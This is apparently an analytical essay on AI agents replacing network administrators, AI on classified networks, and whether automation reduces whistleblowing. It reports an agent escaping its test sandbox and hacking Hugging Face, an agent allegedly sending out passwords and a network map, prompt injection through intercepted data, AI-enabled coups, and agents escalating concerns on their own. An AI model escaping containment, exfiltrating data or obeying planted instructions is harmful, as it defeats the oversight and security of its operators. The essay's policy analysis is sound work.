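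The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agent being tested got out of the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place on July 11–13, and the company discovered on July 20 that its own models were probably responsible.

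An employer that wants an agent to restart servers would not remove the agent's safeguards and tell it to hack, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary administration agent would do something similar. It is more informative about supervision, because one of the leading AI companies took about a week to recognize what its own models had done, and most employers have less expertise and weaker monitoring. A former federal chief information officer told Nextgov that anyone who tells a dog to hunt in the yard should first close the back gate. Agencies that already found it hard to monitor human administrators have good reason to be slow to give agents the same access rights.

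### AI on government and classified networks

Officials have to review the risks of new software and authorize it before it can run on a classified network, and a major change can mean another review. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an agency may finish approving one after its maker has replaced it. SIPRNet, JWICS and NSANet are also separate from the internet, so a model that runs in a company's own data centers has to be installed inside the government's network.

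The government is nevertheless bringing AI models onto these networks. In May 2026 the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az, relaying a report by Defence Express, wrote that the Pentagon had cleared AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for work at the Secret level. The operations the systems would perform were not disclosed. The same month, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a task force to assess how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. In June Tom's Hardware covered a report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for offensive hacking, with some of the company's engineers working inside the agency.

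An AI system can analyze documents or find weaknesses in an enemy's software without controlling the NSA's servers. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a freely roaming agent, and only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. There is no public evidence that an AI agent holds administrator rights on SIPRNet, JWICS or NSANet. Agencies might well keep such a deployment secret, so the lack of public evidence is less informative than it would be for a bank or a hospital.

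The one public allegation of an agent with such rights on a Pentagon network concerns NIPRNet, which is unclassified. In October 2026 *WIRED* reported that an employee of the contractor Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. According to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the employee's credentials gave the agent administrative access for about two months, and it appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* notes that the Pentagon had already barred its staff from using Claude. If the report is right, the agent got its privileges from one worker, without any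 official review. That is harder to do on a classified network, because the air gap prevents a personal account from reaching the AI company's servers.

The NSA would face an unusual form of the manipulation problem. Its databases are full of messages from foreign governments and armed groups, some of whom expect the agency to read them. An agent with administrator rights that handled this material could come across instructions an adversary had written for it. The NSA could reduce the danger by keeping the agents that run its servers away from the contents of its databases, much as it should have kept Snowden away from his colleagues' personal drives.

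### Jobs, and two occupations that may change first

Employment of network and computer systems administrators began to decline slowly before employers could buy these agents. According to O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, the United States had 331,500 of these administrators in 2024, and the government projects 317,700 in 2034, a fall of 4 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects about 14,300 openings a year as people retire or change occupation, slightly more than the total number of jobs projected to be lost over the decade.

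The Stack reported in 2024 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had switched from predicting growth in the occupation to predicting decline. The bureau blamed outsourcing and DevOps, in which software developers use automated tools to run the systems they build. Some of the work is moving to cloud companies. The bureau projects that employment at businesses that provide computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting will grow by 20.3 percent by 2034. Official projections change slowly and could miss a sudden shift to AI, but so far they show the occupation shrinking gradually.

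AI agents have advanced further in software engineering. Anthropic claimed in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. Anthropic was describing its own product, but Fu and colleagues also describe coding agents as ubiquitous in software work and say that incident response has had less attention. A programmer can test an agent's code on a copy of the system, have a colleague review it and discard it if it is bad, whereas an administrator's agent often works on the only live system, where a wrong command takes effect immediately.

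Customer service is also likely to change sooner, because an AI agent that answers questions about a late parcel needs access to only one customer's order and can pass a difficult case to a person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall. Administrators' work may be just as easy to automate, but an administrator could shut down the whole organization with one mistake, which few employees in the other two occupations could do.

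### Which tasks now, which soon and which not yet

AI agents will probably be among the first to take over large parts of administrators' work, but not among the first to replace the administrators themselves. The table gives a rough forecast for ordinary company networks. "Now" means usable products exist, "soon" means by about 2029, and "not yet" means later, if at all.

| Task | Advises | Acts after approval | Acts alone |
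|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Now | Now | Now, for sorting alerts and starting investigations |
| Patching | Now | Now | Soon, for routine updates that software can reverse |
| Incident repair | Now | Now | Now for a few pre-approved fixes; not yet for unfamiliar faults |
| Account management | Now | Soon | Not yet |
| Data transfer | Now | Soon, within one network | Not yet between networks |

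Monitoring comes first because an agent can do it with read access, and a false alarm usually wastes only someone's time. The agent still needs tight limits on what it can read. Scripts already install many routine patches, so an agent is most useful when an update fails and someone has to decide whether to reverse it. In incident repair, the employer can list a few safe actions for the agent, such as restarting a program, and leave the rest to people. That list could grow quickly as models improve, since the best scores on single repairs are already above 60 percent.

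Account management is harder to hand over to AI agents than its simple steps suggest. Customers complain when an agent botches a repair and the service stays down, but if an agent gives someone too much access, nothing breaks and nobody may notice for years, as with the permissions that let Manning read cables from Reykjavik. An agent that can grant rights might also be able to extend its own. FedTech's *IT Futurist* (2025) reports that David Voelker, a Navy official, wanted AI to help with the need-to-know problem by drafting the rules for who may open a document, which security managers would then check.

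Moving files within one network is routine, and scripts already do much of it. Before files move between networks, the employer has to decide whether the information may leave a protected system, and a mistake can be impossible to reverse once the data is outside. If an air gap separates the networks, someone also has to carry the disc or drive.

Most of these steps will probably come several years later on classified networks, because agencies have to authorize each system and an error could expose secrets as well as interrupt a service. The NSA could move sooner on monitoring, where its need is greatest and an AI agent can be useful without the power to change anything.

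## Would fewer human administrators mean fewer disclosures?

If AI agents took over most administrators' work, fewer people would hold accounts that reach across a whole network. Keith Alexander wanted that in 2013 because he thought it would make secrets safer. People who value leaks as a check on secret programs can start from the same facts and reach a gloomier conclusion:

1. A large disclosure needs a person with broad access and a motive.
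2. Automation removes many of the people with broad access.
3. Software does not disclose secrets on its own initiative.
4. Wrongdoing in secret programs will therefore stay hidden longer.

### Who can expose a secret program

Manning and Snowden both had broad access and a motive. But the argument's conclusion is about exposing wrongdoing, which can take very little material. The most consequential document Snowden released was a single court order. A lawyer whose job included handling that order could have leaked it without privileged access. One source for *The New York Times*'s 2005 story on warrantless surveillance was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who later publicly identified himself.

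Some disclosures happen without an insider. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) gives the example of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign to disrupt political groups. It began to become public after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971.

Technical insiders still matter because they can supply documents. Hagen points out that confessions and rumors often fail to get an alleged plot accepted as fact. In May 2006 *USA Today*, citing unnamed sources, reported that phone companies were giving the NSA Americans' call records. The next month the newspaper said it could not confirm this for two of the three companies it had named, and the program ran for another nine years. Officials could not dismiss the leaked Verizon order in the same way.

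Administrators can also come across programs they have no part in. Hagen notes that another philosopher, M Dentith, described Snowden as an outsider who discovered the surveillance, not one of the people conducting it, but replies that Snowden was still inside the institution. Both are right. People who run a secret program have usually heard and accepted the official case for it, but an administrator with inside access may discover the program without having accepted that case. Losing administrators could therefore remove a disproportionate number of potential whistleblowers.

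### The arithmetic

Suppose that *n* people could each expose a program, and that each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disclosure that year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* were 1 in 5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a disclosure among 1,000 people would be about 18 percent a year. The NSA had roughly that many administrators in 2013. With 100 people, the chance would be about 2 percent a year. The average wait for a disclosure would grow from about five and a half years to about 50, and the chance of one within ten years would fall from 86 percent to 18 percent.

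Nobody knows the real value of *p*. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three exposed secrets, including PRISM. He assumed that by the time a secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. PRISM had run for about six years, which implies a chance of at least 11.6 percent a year for the whole group. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as people who could have exposed it, and calculated a *p* of at least 4.09 in a million. The same method gave a figure 60 times higher for an FBI scandal over faulty forensic evidence, which involved 500 people and also took six years to come out.

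| Basis for *p* | Yearly chance per person | With 1,000 people | With 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's NSA case | About 1 in 245,000 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Illustration | 1 in 5,000 | 18% | 2% |
| Grimes's FBI case | About 1 in 4,100 | 22% | 2.4% |
| NSA case if only 300 people knew | About 1 in 2,400 | 34% | 4% |

The last row reflects the objection by the science writer Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, that Grimes had counted the whole NSA workforce "from director down to janitor", when the number involved might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes deliberately chose a high number to get the lowest plausible *p*. This suited his aim of showing that even very discreet people could not keep a huge conspiracy secret, but it makes the NSA figure a poor guide to how often people with real access disclose what they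 know.

Hagen's main objection was that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true *p* could be lower. Grimes acknowledged the problem but thought his other cautious assumptions more than made up for it. Hagen also doubted that the cases belonged in one model. In the third case, the Tuskegee study, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated while researchers published the results in medical journals. Snowden, by contrast, took great risks to reveal something the NSA was hiding. The estimates rest on three very different cases and on guesses about how many people knew, so they are too weak to support a forecast.

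Grimes's original formula also mishandled shrinking groups, such as an agency that cuts its staff. Robbins noticed that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, even though a published secret can't become secret again. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that its conclusions should survive a new analysis. Grimes corrected the formula that March in a *Correction* (2016) and said that the conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people, a point Robbins had largely conceded.

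The correction matters more for automation. Suppose a program runs for five years under 1,000 administrators and then for five more under 100. At the illustrative odds, the chance that someone exposes it within those ten years is about 67 percent. The original formula would give about 18 percent, because it ignores the larger staff of the first five years.

### Why people do not leak independently

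In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls his model "memoryless", meaning that earlier events do not change the odds. But people considering a disclosure pay close attention to earlier ones. Snowden knew what had happened to Manning and Drake. One leak can encourage another, a harsh sentence can deter potential leakers, and a shocking new program can give hundreds of people a motive in the same year.

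Shared motives reduce the effect of a staff cut. Suppose that nobody has a reason to leak in four years out of five, and that everyone's *p* rises to 1 in 1,000 in the fifth. The average is still 1 in 5,000. With 1,000 people, the average yearly chance of a disclosure falls from 18 percent to about 13 percent. With 100 people, it stays near 2 percent. Cutting 90 percent of the staff therefore reduces the chance to about a seventh of its previous level, rather than the ninth expected without shared motives.

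Cutting administrators could also give them a motive to disclose. Grimes suggested that rapidly removing members of a conspiracy would spread panic and disunity among the rest, which would raise *p*. Layoffs are a milder version of this. A commenter on Schneier's 2013 post about the NSA's plan wrote that disgruntled former employees had caused most of the security incidents he had helped resolve. If *p* tripled while 1,000 administrators waited to learn who would lose their jobs, the chance of a disclosure that year would be about 45 percent.

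The effect of a cut also depends on which accounts are removed, because most employees cannot open most secrets, and most of those who can will never leak any. The formula gives everyone the same access and the same temptation, so removing a payroll clerk lowers the estimated risk as much as removing Snowden.

### Who would still have access

Manning was an analyst with an ordinary account, and Snowden took some of his documents while working as an analyst. Agents that only run servers would not replace either of those jobs. Suppose an agency has 1,000 administrators and 9,000 analysts, each with the illustrative *p*. If it removes 900 administrators, the yearly chance of a disclosure falls only from 86 to 84 percent. Another of Schneier's readers asked whether the NSA was "exchanging Snowden type problems to Manning type problems". The argument becomes much stronger if AI replaces analysts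 as well, because the agency would then need fewer people whose job is to read secrets.

If an agency cuts its administrators, those who remain may each have access to more files. Suppose each of 1,000 administrators can open a tenth of an agency's files, so about 100 of them can open any particular file. The agency then keeps only 100 administrators but lets each one open everything. There are still 100 people who can expose a given program, and the chance that one of them does so is unchanged, but a single leaker can now take ten times as much.

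An agency can avoid this by separating the right to run a machine from the right to read what is on it. An AI agent can move an encrypted file or restart a server without opening any documents, and its human supervisor doesn't need to open them either. Administrators would then have fewer chances to expose a program, but most of that reduction would come from the separation, which an agency could introduce without AI.

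The AI system also needs engineers to install it, set its permissions, approve its riskier actions and find out what went wrong when it fails. Some of them would probably work for the company that makes it, which would put them in much the same position as Snowden at Dell.

These engineers would need the agent's logs, which could themselves be worth stealing. A full log would record the commands the agent ran, the files it touched and often passages it read while looking for a fault. A thief who copied it would get a guide to the network and some of its secrets. But the log could also help investigators establish what a leaker took, which the NSA never managed to do convincingly for Snowden.

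### Could an AI system refuse or disclose?

A reasonable working assumption is that software on a classified network will not blow the whistle. Unlike a script, an AI agent might raise objections, and evaluations cited in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) found that agents can escalate concerns or act as whistleblowers. But an agent on a classified network would have no connection to a journalist, and no government agency would knowingly install an agent that looked for a way to contact one. An agent could still release secrets by mistake, or because an adversary planted instructions in its data, but such a release would be no more likely to expose an unlawful program than a lawful one.

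Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse an order or expose it. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to the leader would no longer need their cooperation. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to an agency that wants to spy on political opponents.

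In an intelligence agency, losing people who could expose abuse seems more serious than losing people who could refuse to take part. One person can expose a program, but refusal stops it only if managers cannot find replacements. Binney and two colleagues left the NSA in 2001, and the warrantless surveillance continued without them. Refusal works better against a coup, which needs many people to act together in public.

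One reply to the argument is that AI can be made to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic intends its model to have and says that the document directly shapes the model's behavior. An AI system's refusal could be firmer than a person's, because a manager could not get around it by asking another copy of the same model. But the developer could remove that refusal from every copy with one update, and an agency could buy a different model. The public would then depend on a company's or an official's decision, which it might never hear about.

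A commenter on the LessWrong forum gave a different reply in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, arguing that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. A sensible plotter might therefore keep more human staff. This gives leaders a selfish reason for caution but offers everyone else little reassurance. A reckless leader might ignore the danger, and an AI system that escaped the leader's control could be worse.

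### Spies, reckless leaks and a lost check

The formula treats a spy, a boastful airman and a whistleblower alike. Since Snowden, most of the known technical insiders who removed American secrets have exposed no unlawful program. Jareh Dalke, who worked at the NSA for less than a month in 2022 as an information systems security designer, tried to sell documents to someone he thought was a Russian agent. He was sentenced to nearly 22 years in prison. When a spy succeeds, the secrets go to a foreign government, not the public. Even an admirer of Snowden could reasonably want an agency to give fewer people access like Dalke's.

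The opposing case rests on far fewer disclosures, but important ones. Judges, officials and members of the intelligence committees knew about the telephone records program for years, and none of them told the public. Courts found it unlawful only after Snowden released the Verizon order. Schneier called leaking "the civil disobedience of our age" and thought Alexander would have to get used to it.

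The possibility of a leak can also restrain officials when no leak occurs. The advisers who reviewed surveillance for Obama in 2013 described an informal "front-page rule" that officials should not run a secret operation they could not defend to the public if the press revealed it. Officials have less reason to follow the rule if they think a program will almost certainly stay secret.

Leaks are an unreliable check because they depend on who happens to have access and what else that person takes. Snowden's archive contained the NSA's targets in China as well as the Verizon order. An agency cannot tell future spies from future whistleblowers, so it cannot close only the spies' accounts. Its case for closing accounts is much stronger if the public has another way to learn about unlawful programs.

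### What could replace a disclosure

A leaker can disclose information without anyone in government agreeing that the public should know it. Every lawful substitute is less independent of officials, and the telephone records program is a useful test of how much each could still have revealed.

Independent auditors could use AI agents' logs to check every search and file transfer instead of relying on what employees remember. This would help them catch violations such as the NSA's improper alert list. It would help less with the telephone program as a whole, because an auditor who questioned it in 2012 would have found a court order approving it. Auditors also need protection from the officials they examine, and the January 2025 dismissals showed how easily a president can remove them.

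Congress could give every member, along with a cleared aide, the right to read about any program before the member votes on the law that authorizes it. In 2011 this would have informed many more representatives about the telephone program, but voters still would not have known about it, since Senator Wyden had access and felt unable to describe it publicly.

Members of Congress have ways to publish secrets. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Since 1976, the Senate's rules have also let its intelligence committee ask the full Senate to vote on releasing information over the president's objection. No senator used either method to reveal the telephone program. Stronger congressional access to secrets would replace more of what leakers do if a minority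 of a committee could force such a vote.

Requiring the government to publish court rulings comes closest to replacing insiders' disclosures of secret law. This would have worked badly in 2006 because the judge who approved the telephone program wrote no opinion, so judges would also have to give their reasons. The requirement would not reveal programs that no court approves, such as the tapping of Google's cables. Officials can also ignore a deadline that carries no penalty, as they did in September 2026 with the ruling on search filters. Congress could give them a strong reason to comply by suspending the authority to collect data until the government published the ruling.

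Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for AI systems, including rules against helping anyone seize power illegally and independent tests for hidden loyalties. An agency could also require its AI agents to report apparent violations to an inspector general. An agent might notice an improper search that a tired administrator would miss, but it could also overwhelm investigators with false alarms. Its reports would go through the same internal channel that was open to Snowden, with the same limits.
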